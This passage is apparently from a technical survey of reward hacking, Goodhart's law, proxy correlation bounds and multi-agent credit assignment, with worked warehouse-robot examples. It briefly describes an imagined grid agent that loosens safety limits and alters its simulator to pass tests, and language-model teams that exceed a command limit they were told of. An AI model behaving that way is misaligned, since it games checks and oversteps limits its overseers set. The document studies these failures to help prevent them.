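Here F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The return is linear in these visit counts. If a controller tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow for the whole episode, its visit counts are the average of the two policies' counts, and its return under any reward is the average of their returns.

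Suppose three policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 3, 1 and 0. Both rewards rank them A, B, C. If the controller plays A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise, this mixture has a true return of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a proxy return of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Moving from B to this mixture raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.8.

A controller that mixes A and C must play A half the time to match B's true return, but only a third of the time to match B's proxy return. If it plays A with any probability between 1/3 and 1/2, it does better than B on the proxy return and worse on the true return. This disagreement disappears only if the proxy gives B a return of 1.5, halfway between C and A, as the true reward does. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy must match the true return in the spacing of policies as well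 as their order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, with a constant reward, but the theorem allows both. Rewards that rank policies identically can still be quite different. For example, adding a potential-based shaping reward changes the reward function but not the ranking.

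The coin toss at the start requires memory, since the controller must keep to its choice. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this. In a corridor, it would choose left or right afresh at every step. The theorem covers these policies too, because small changes to their action probabilities can shift the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. If two linear functions differ in direction, some of these small shifts will increase one and decrease the other.

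Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The exceptions are finite sets of policies. If a set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a proxy that is unhackable on that set, ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't treat them all as equal. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when a pair of policies is tied, just before their order would reverse, since ties are allowed. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. There may be little room for a simpler proxy, though. In an environment with two states and two actions in each, the four deterministic policies have 24 strict orderings, of which rewards can produce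 12. In each of those 12, a proxy can tie exactly one pair of policies without tying all four.

A hackable proxy may still do no harm. In the example, A is best by both rewards, so a learner that keeps raising the proxy return until it reaches A achieves what the designers want, even if it loses true return on the way. The definition also counts policies with low proxy return and high true return, which training on the proxy would rarely find. For these reasons, Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they suggest that later work should weigh each bad step by how likely training is to take it.

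### Teammates who randomise separately

The mixture of A and C assumes a central controller. Suppose that in A both warehouse robots keep left, in C both keep right, and in B robot 1 works while robot 2 stays parked. The controller can toss one coin and send both robots the same way. Decentralised robots each toss their own coin, so they may keep to different sides unless they share a random signal, such as a number that both read from the same clock.

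If each robot independently keeps left with probability 0.4, both keep left with probability 0.16 and both keep right with probability 0.36. Otherwise they choose different sides, and we assume that they jam and earn nothing under either reward. The true return is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 and the proxy return is 0.48. Both returns are below B's, so this step no longer hacks the proxy. But if each robot keeps left with probability 0.6, the true return is 0.72 and the proxy return is 1.08, which makes the proxy hackable.

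Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for a single controller in a finite environment and don't extend it to decentralised teams. The later work on correlated proxies and Goodhart's law also assumes one controller. Part of the theorem still applies to teams. If robot 2's policy stays fixed and robot 1 sees the whole state, robot 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A proxy that is unhackable for the team must therefore rank robot 1's policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all of those policies the same value. This argument doesn't show what happens when both robots change their policies at once or see only part of the floor.

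### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost no realistic proxy could be unhackable, so the definition can't separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. They start from the observation that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, a city might pick average speed to stand in for short commutes.

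Their definition therefore needs a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

The two definitions often disagree. In the first two cases below, assume that the proxy correlates with the truth under the base policy.

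| Case | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| B is the base policy, and training ends at A | Hackable | No hacking |
| As the proxy return rises, the true return climbs from 1 (the base policy) to 2, then falls to 1.1 | Hackable | No hacking |
| The "proxy" is the true reward with its sign reversed | Hackable | Not a proxy, so no hacking |
| Cars stop on the ramp, and commutes become longer than under the base policy | Hackable | Hacking |

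The second case shows a limitation of the newer definition. The team's true return has fallen by almost half from its peak, but it is still higher than the old system's. The designers would consider this a failure if they compared it with the peak, but not if they compared it with the old system.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. Three come from Pan and colleagues, but in the insulin environment Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two objectives, making patient health the true reward and low cost the proxy. In the fourth, a language model learns from the scores of a small reward model, and a larger reward model's scores serve as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot on a grid waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered to it. In each environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under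 the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, kept near base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
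| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy that performed worse than the base policy every time. The proxy's correlation with the true reward under ordinary behaviour gives no protection once training moves the policy away from that behaviour. For example, human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's data show almost nothing about how that affects commutes.

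### Staying near the base policy

The fourth column of the table comes from a penalty on leaving the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derive it from a bound that holds for every policy whose states and actions all appear under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have shifted from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state–action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

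Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true return must have risen by at least 0.41. If χ² is 5, the bound is −0.43, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees improvement. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

Developers of language models commonly use a similar penalty on changes in the model's action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in visits instead, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but it can move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities did not clearly improve on the base policy in the insulin or pandemic simulators.

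These results are more favourable than designers could expect in practice, because the researchers picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown. They instead train against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. For a given policy, that worst case is

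true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With the numbers above, the guarantee is 0.5 when χ² is 1.25 and −0.4 when χ² is 5, slightly better than before. In experiments on the same five tasks, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes still reached situations the base policy never visits, because the network that estimates the shift in visits had too little training.

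Their method also needs r, and measuring r requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The values they kept, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, are settings and don't measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward. Both methods also need a decent base policy to stay near. For cases without one, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human comparisons to correct the proxy itself.

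### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam results normally reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat to raise them.

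In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study the form of the law in which training that raises the proxy return first raises the true return and later lowers it. They explain this using the geometry of visit counts. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points form a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A reward is an arrow, and a policy's return increases as its point moves in the arrow's direction. Before comparing two arrows, they remove any part that can't affect the choice of policy, such as a constant added to every reward. The angle between the remaining arrows is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. A useful proxy that is unhackable over all stochastic policies therefore has an angle of zero to the true reward.

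A single robot that divides its time between waiting, careful work and rushed work can illustrate the whole process. An hour of careful work delivers 2 parcels, both intact. An hour of rushed work delivers 3, of which 1 is intact. The proxy reward is the number of parcels delivered, so an hour of waiting, careful work or rushed work earns 0, 2 or 3 respectively. The true reward is the number of intact parcels delivered, which gives 0, 2 and 1. The angle between the two arrows is about 49°.

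Suppose the robot starts at random, spending a third of its time on each activity, and training always changes these shares in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The shares must add up to 1, so each one changes in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below the average of 5/3. Waiting is 5/3 below the average, careful work is 1/3 above it and rushed work is 4/3 above it. The robot therefore spends less time waiting and more on both kinds of work, and the true return rises.

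| Stage of training | Waiting | Careful | Rushed | Proxy return per hour | True return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| No waiting left | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Once the robot has stopped waiting, it can increase one kind of work only by cutting the other. Each hour switched from careful to rushed work adds 1 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return. In geometric terms, the point has reached an edge of the region, and moving along that edge to raise the proxy return lowers the true return.

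The same thing happens in larger environments. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°, the first stretch of a path from a point inside the region always raises the true return. The path has to turn each time it meets a new face, and after any turn it may begin to lower the true return. With every turn, the path becomes less aligned with the proxy's arrow and the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks, so the risk grows as training continues. A fall in the true return is less likely when the angle is small. This picture assumes an algorithm that climbs roughly by the steepest route, and it doesn't by itself explain the sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues found.

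To see how often the true return falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, cliffs with a risk of slipping, random environments of up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the proxies were random blends, this figure is weak evidence of how often a deliberately designed proxy will fail. Giving later rewards less weight made the falls less severe.

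### When to stop training

If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the truth is at most θ, they can stop before any fall. The rule compares successive policies π₁, π₂ and so on during training. Stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(proxy return of πᵢ₊₁ − proxy return of πᵢ) ÷ (distance between their visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

As long as the left side is at least as large as the right, no true reward within the angle θ can fall on that step. Once it is smaller, some true reward within the angle would fall. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the comparison the other way round, but its theorem requires this direction.)

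In the robot example, the proxy's arrow is about 2.16 long after subtracting the average reward. With θ at 49°, the right side of the stopping rule is about 1.63. During the first stretch, the proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge it gains only 0.71, so training stops once the robot no longer waits, with a true return of 1.40. If the designers were sure the angle was no more than about 19°, the rule would let training continue to the end.

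Early stopping can lose true return because the rule has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle. Suppose most parcels survive rushed work, and an hour of it delivers 2.5 intact parcels. Continuing to the end would then bring a true return of 2.5, but designers who still allow for an angle of 49° stop at 2.3. In the original example, early stopping also misses the best policy, which is to work carefully all the time and deliver 2 intact parcels an hour, because the optimisation path never passes through it.

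Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule prevented the fall in every one of their experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If the designers underestimate θ, the rule may stop too late, and in the worst case the result is as bad as ordinary training. Estimating θ usually requires some way to check the true objective, such as expensive expert judgement. The researchers approximated the path because computing it exactly is infeasible in large environments, where the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states.

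For decentralised teams, the region of possible visit counts can have a different shape. A central controller can reach the point halfway between "both keep left" and "both keep right" by flipping one coin for both robots, but robots that randomise separately may be unable to reach it. Training may therefore follow a different path from the one in the geometric account. But the test for a single step compares only two joint policies, and a central controller could have followed either of them, so the rule still prevents a fall if θ is correct, though it may stop at a worse point.

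### From reward hacking to catastrophe

So far the losses have been limited to slow commutes, crushed parcels and sick simulated patients. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when optimising a fixed proxy leads to something far worse. Their theorem concerns consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it. An outcome can be a whole sequence of future observations. The main assumptions are:

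- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to which ones the designers want.

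Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some threshold V, which lies between two reference points. The first is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world completely.

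To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

The number q is the second, worse point of comparison plus half a standard deviation. D(V, q) is V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)), in bits, and it grows as q approaches zero. Each outcome has an average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming at it could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

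The factor 1/p arises because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified case, the outcomes fall into L equally likely groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group, so it needs about L times as much information as it would for one group.

If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is a manageable size. For an agent that maintains an organisation's software, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For D alone to reach one terabyte with V at 0.5, q would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The conclusion that safe proxies are out of reach therefore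 depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem's formula.

The result depends even more on rewards being independent. In the warehouse, a count of undamaged parcels ranks an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups, outcomes within a group share the same reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may stay tiny, because the outcomes in a group may all be possible or impossible together. This seems wrong for a group such as "at least 50 intact deliveries", because the robots can almost always reach some outcome in it, even though any exact sequence of movements is very unlikely to be available. If p is close to 1, the bound shrinks to a few bits.

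The opposite worry is that "undamaged parcels delivered" leaves out injured workers, blocked fire exits and everything else the designers care about. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers can fix any one loophole after they notice it, but the argument is that there are too many to list beforehand. This argument becomes stronger as an agent gains more ways to affect the world, and two robots that can only move, turn and lift have few such ways.

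Trained agents also differ from the agent in the theorem. Learning algorithms search a limited set of policies for a limited time and rarely find an exact maximum. A team trained in a simulator learns about that simulator, which may lack the features an extreme strategy would exploit. Designers often change the reward between training runs, as the StarCraft researchers did when they closed the shield loophole.

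Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show that a proxy can do serious damage without exact optimisation, since training on it alone gave worse results than a sensible base policy in all five environments. But this is a much weaker result than falling below the theorem's threshold, which is lower than what even an uninformed policy achieves. When Karwowski and colleagues ran other experiments, most of the proxies they generated never caused the true reward to fall.

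Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy carrying that many bits, optimised to some level, does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show which proxy or level to choose, and the improvement may be very small.

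Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover the usual practice of stopping training early and deploying an agent whose parameters no longer change. A warehouse robot deployed this way follows the policy it learned and doesn't search for new ways to raise its reward. Some researchers worry that such a system could still behave as if it were maximising something. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when it would be safe.

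## Dividing the team's reward among the agents

The bounds and stopping rules above assume a single controller learning from a single number. With several learners, the designer must also turn the team's result into a learning signal for each agent. The simplest choice is to give every agent the full team reward. This keeps their interests identical, but each warehouse robot learns from a number that depends largely on what the other robots did.

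### Why a team reward is hard to learn from

Suppose the robots' daily deliveries vary randomly and independently, each with a standard deviation of 3, and a better route would let one robot deliver one more parcel a day. If that robot learns from its own deliveries, the learning algorithm has to detect a gain of 1 against a variance of 9. If it learns from the total of n robots, the gain is still 1 but the variance is 9n. The number of days needed to detect the gain grows in proportion to the variance, so a team of 100 needs 50 times as many days as a team of two.

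A team reward also goes to idle agents. If robot 1 delivers ten parcels while robot 2 stays parked, both receive a reward of 10, and the algorithm may make robot 2 more likely to park. The reward is higher on days when both robots work, so the algorithm can eventually correct this, but only by detecting that difference in noisy rewards. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

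### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask how to design individual rewards that produce a high result for the whole system, assuming that the learning algorithms are good at raising whatever reward they receive. They take as given the measure of that result, which they call the world utility, G, and which here is the team reward. They point out that a software designer has more freedom than a government regulating an economy, because people already have wants of their own, while the designer can choose everything that a software agent pursues.

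They look for individual rewards that are both factored and learnable. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if every agent i has a reward gᵢ that meets the following condition. For any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

An agent in a factored system can raise its own reward by changing its own action only if the change also raises the team's.

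Making the individual rewards add up to G doesn't ensure that the agents will maximize G. Suppose the team earns 3 if at least one robot is at shelf X, and 1 if at least one is at shelf Z. Robots at the same shelf split its value equally, so their rewards always add up to G. If Robot 1 is at X, Robot 2 would earn 1.5 by joining it and only 1 by going to Z. It therefore goes to X, and the team earns 3 when it could have earned 4.

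Learnability compares how strongly a reward depends on the agent's own action and on everyone else's:

learnability of gᵢ = (sensitivity of gᵢ to agent i's action) ÷ (sensitivity of gᵢ to the other agents' actions)

The team reward is always factored, since gᵢ and G are then the same function, but its learnability falls as the team grows. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has infinite learnability but usually isn't factored. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a system can't in general have both properties in full for all its agents. In the shelf example, whether robot 2 helps the team by going to Z depends on whether another robot is already there, so a reward that ignores the other robots can't always rank robot 2's options correctly.

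### The difference reward

A good compromise is to pay each agent the difference that its presence makes:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

Suppose agent i changes its action, which turns z into z′. The other agents' actions stay the same, so z′ without i is identical to z without i. The subtracted term therefore cancels:

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z)

The difference reward rises or falls by exactly as much as the team reward, so it is factored.

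For example, suppose all shelves are now worth the same, and let G be the number of shelves with at least one robot. Robots 1 and 2 stand at X, and robot 3 stands at Y, so G is 2. Without robot 1, the team would still cover both shelves, so D₁ = 2 − 2 = 0. Without robot 3, the team would cover only X, so D₃ = 2 − 1 = 1. If robot 1 moves to an empty shelf Z, G rises to 3 and D₁ becomes 3 − 2 = 1.

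| Reward | Robot 1 at X | Robot 1 at Z |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward G | 2 | 3 |
| Robot 1's pay if standing at any shelf earns 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward of robot 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference reward of robot 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference reward of robot 3 | 1 | 1 |

A reward of 1 for standing at any shelf gives robot 1 no reason to move, but the difference reward gives it a reason. Robot 1's move doesn't change robot 3's difference reward, because it doesn't affect what robot 3 contributes. It does raise robot 2's difference reward, even though robot 2 did nothing, so an agent's difference reward can still depend partly on what its teammates do.

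If G is the number of parcels delivered and the robots don't get in each other's way, Dᵢ is the number robot i delivers. The variance in the earlier example is then 9 for any team size.

Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be without him. Instead of removing agent i from the calculation, designers can replace its action with any fixed one. The reward is still factored because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did. They can also subtract the average of G over the actions the agent might have taken, which gives a reward called the aristocrat utility. If robot 1 picks a shelf at random, G is 2, 2 or 3, with an average of 7/3. Standing at X then earns −1/3 and moving to Z earns 2/3, which is still a gain of 1. Under certain approximations, the aristocrat utility is the difference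 reward with the highest learnability, but the average can be hard to compute.

The calculation is harder when agents react to each other. Suppose robot 1 can take a short route that blocks robot 2, or a longer one that leaves the aisle free. On the short route, robot 1 delivers 5 parcels and robot 2 delivers 6, so G is 11. On the long route, they deliver 4 and 10, so G is 14. If the designers erase only robot 1's deliveries from the day's log, D₁ is 11 − 6 = 5 for the short route and 14 − 10 = 4 for the long one, so robot 1 gets a higher reward for blocking the aisle.

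The subtraction went wrong because robot 2's deliveries depended on robot 1's route. Wolpert and colleagues require the designers to set everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set, to a fixed value. Here that includes robot 2's deliveries, so D₁ becomes 11 or 14. This reward is factored again, but it also contains all of robot 2's noise. The designers could instead run the simulator without robot 1. If robot 2 then delivers 10, D₁ is 1 for the short route and 4 for the long one. These values are correct and less noisy, but computing them takes an extra simulation for every agent.

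### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a problem about a popular bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend. A night that y agents attend is worth y · exp(−y/6) to the group, which is highest at y = 6 and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. The agents learn only from the rewards they received for each night in earlier weeks.

With the difference reward, the agents found the best arrangement, which puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. They also found it with the team reward, but needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the difference reward.

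When the agents shared each night's value equally, results grew worse over time. After 2,000 weeks of learning in a typical run, the agents had spread themselves evenly across the nights, with about 24 on each. The group then earned 3.25 per week, compared with 6.01 under the team reward and 13.05 under the difference reward.

The formula explains the bad result. An agent that leaves the crowd of 132 to become the seventh guest on a good night raises its share from almost nothing to about 0.31. The group loses, however, because that night's value falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Under the difference reward, the agent would lose 0.03 by moving, so it stays.

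Even in this problem, the team reward worked well in small groups. A difference reward may therefore help little in a warehouse with two robots but a lot in one with a hundred.

In Tumer and Wolpert's experiment, each agent controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a group. The goal was to make the group's average error as small as possible. A hundred agents struggled to learn from the team reward and did best with the aristocrat utility. As the number of devices rose to 1,000, only agents rewarded with the aristocrat utility used the wider choice to get clearly better results. The wonderful life utility didn't produce this improvement even though it is factored, so a factored reward can still contain too much noise.

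### Errors in the team reward

Because Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G, it reproduces every mistake in G. For example, the robot can work carefully and deliver 2 intact parcels an hour, or rush and deliver 3, of which only 1 is intact. If G counts all deliveries, the difference reward is 2 for careful work and 3 for rushed work. This credits the robot with exactly what it adds to G, but the robot learns to rush and damages 2 of every 3 parcels. It may learn this sooner than it would from the team reward, because less noise hides the gain.

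Factoredness also covers only changes by one agent at a time. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise G alone, but two agents acting together might. For example, if one of the robots that both keep right switches to the left alone, it lowers both its difference reward and the team reward, so neither reward leads the pair to the better convention. For the same reason, factoredness does not rule out collusion, in which several agents change their behaviour together.

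### Estimating credit

In a large learning system, designers rarely have a formula for what would have happened without one agent, so they estimate it. COMA trains a neural network, called a critic, to predict the team's return for each action an agent could have taken if its teammates' actions stayed the same. The number of joint actions grows quickly with team size, and ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million. VDN and QMIX instead build the team's predicted return from one estimate per agent. VDN adds the estimates, and QMIX combines them so that raising one never lowers the team's predicted return.

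Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, study teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what earlier members did, as many teams of language models do. They extend the aristocrat utility to these teams. Agent k's credit is the change in the expected team reward R when its action becomes known:

credit of agent k = E[R | actions 1 to k] − E[R | actions 1 to k − 1]

Suppose a team of three agents has an expected reward of 0.5 before anyone acts. The first agent's plan raises it to 0.7, the second agent's draft lowers it to 0.6, and the third agent's final version earns a reward of 1. If each agent's credit is the change in expected reward after it acts, the credits are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The second agent receives a negative signal even though the team succeeded.

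To estimate these expectations without a critic, COSAC fits the observed team rewards as a sum of one term per agent and then samples how later agents would have continued. It estimates the reward for each sample from the fitted sum, so it needs no extra scores. C3 instead runs the later agents again and scores each new result, which takes a lot of computation if scoring means running tests or consulting another model.

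The sum can miss rewards that depend on a combination of choices. In a game where two agents earn 1 if their choices are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise, neither choice is good or bad by itself. With a term added for each pair of actions, the model explained 64% of the variation in new rewards, up from 18%. However, the number of combinations becomes large when there are many agents.

On simulated problems, giving every agent the shared reward worked slightly better than COSAC in teams of two. The two methods performed about equally in teams of four, and in larger teams COSAC lost less reward during learning. This fits the pattern from the bar problem.

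Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They varied the team reward between individual correctness and correct consensus, which rewards the team for agreeing on the right answer. The table compares COSAC with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same credit.

| Team reward | Average in training, MA-GRPO | Average in training, COSAC | Final, MA-GRPO | Final, COSAC |
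|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Giving each agent separate credit seems to help more when success depends on agreement, but the evidence is weak. The test used only ten questions, chosen because the models disagreed at first and had room to improve, and the final scores are within about two standard errors of each other.

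Choosing between these rewards means choosing G, and no method of assigning credit determines which G to choose. An agent late in the order can produce consensus by copying the earlier answers. This would defeat the purpose if the designers wanted four independent checks.

In a second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs together, and their reward was the fraction of tests that each program passed. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward. One of the ten tasks accounts for 81% of this gain. Without that task, the average shortfall from a perfect score during training was still 24% smaller with COSAC than with the shared reward. Across all ten tasks, both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

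### Help that a teammate cannot see

Estimates of credit depend on what the agents have experienced, and some contributions barely show up in that experience. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a reward when it opens its own door. When both doors are open, each agent also receives a collective reward equal to the two door rewards combined. To earn it, the agent that opens its door first must drop the key for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether a teammate left it there.

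Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including COMA, VDN and QMIX. With every method, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With several, they stopped dropping the key altogether.

Suppose each door is worth 1, so the collective reward is 2. If the second agent finds the key and opens its door only 5% of the time, dropping the key is worth 0.1 on average to the first agent. If the first agent drops the key too early, it can lose the reward of 1 for its own door. While both agents are still learning, a loss therefore follows a dropped key more often than a gain does. COMA's critic is meant to isolate the effect of an action like dropping the key, but it has to learn that effect from the rare episodes in which the second agent then opens its door.

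Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When Malenfant and Richards also let each agent see its own last action, agents trained independently by a standard method began to succeed far more often than chance, although results varied widely between runs. The methods designed for teams still failed. Correcting the independent agents' updates to account for how the collective reward depends on the teammate's policy made success more consistent. The experiment covers only one task with two agents, but it shows that an algorithm designed for credit assignment can do worse than one that treats the teammate as part of the environment.

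### Local goals that miss the team's goal

Designers can also write a separate goal for each agent instead of dividing G. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces how this approach departs from what the designers intended. The designers start with a specification for the whole system, such as "collect all the targets in as few steps as possible". They approximate it once when they split it into a reward and a set of observations for each agent, and again when a learning algorithm or planner produces policies that satisfy those local specifications only most of the time. The researchers assume that the original specification is perfect, but note in passing that writing it down is usually an approximation too.

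A team can fail its global specification even if every agent meets its local one exactly. Altmann and colleagues call this emergence, and they built two grid worlds to produce it. In both, an agent receives −1 for each step and 50 for each target. It observes its own position and the nearest target's, but not the other agent. They tested planning agents, which compute a short route through all the targets, and learning agents, which were trained separately and then run together, as might happen with robots from different vendors.

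In the first world, two agents collect coins arranged along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the coins at either end, so it may head for the one its teammate will reach sooner. It then follows its teammate from coin to coin and never collects any. In an example with five coins, the teammate collected them all in 20 steps. In the second world, each agent must pass through the same doorway to reach its target in the opposite room. Both arrive at the same moment and block each other until time runs out.

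A difference reward would show that the chasing agent contributes nothing, since its teammate needs 20 steps with or without it. But agents that practise alone never compete for a coin or a doorway, so they can't learn to make way for each other during that training, whatever the reward.

Altmann and colleagues therefore changed the local specifications. For the planning agents, they made the penalty for a step depend on the agent's position, which broke the tie between the coins and made the two routes through the doorway differ in length. For the learning agents, they changed how an agent picks its target. In the coin world, a coin counted as farther away if the other agent stood in the path. In the doorway world, one agent first had to visit an extra square, which delayed it by two steps.

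With these changes, the agents split the five coins between them. The researchers then generated 20 random arrangements of coins, 15 of which had produced the chasing behaviour, and the changes saved at least four steps on average. In the doorway world, where the agents had never finished before, learning agents now finished in 13 steps and planning agents in 16.8 on average.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the position-dependent costs are meant to change which route is best for an agent. The designers don't care which row a robot walks through, so the new reward describes their goal less literally but produces better teamwork. They could write this reward only because they had seen the failure and knew where it happened. The learning results also exclude failed training runs, one of ten in the coin world and four of ten in the doorway world.

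### A limit that no agent owns

A rule about the team's total is especially hard to split into local goals. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. Neither has spent anything, so each may validly spend 6, but together they spend 12. Each agent's check passes because neither record contains the total.

Heng tested this with teams of language models on a software task. A planner, an executor and a verifier could run up to 20 commands between them.

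| Arrangement | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| Team told of the limit | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 |
| System refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

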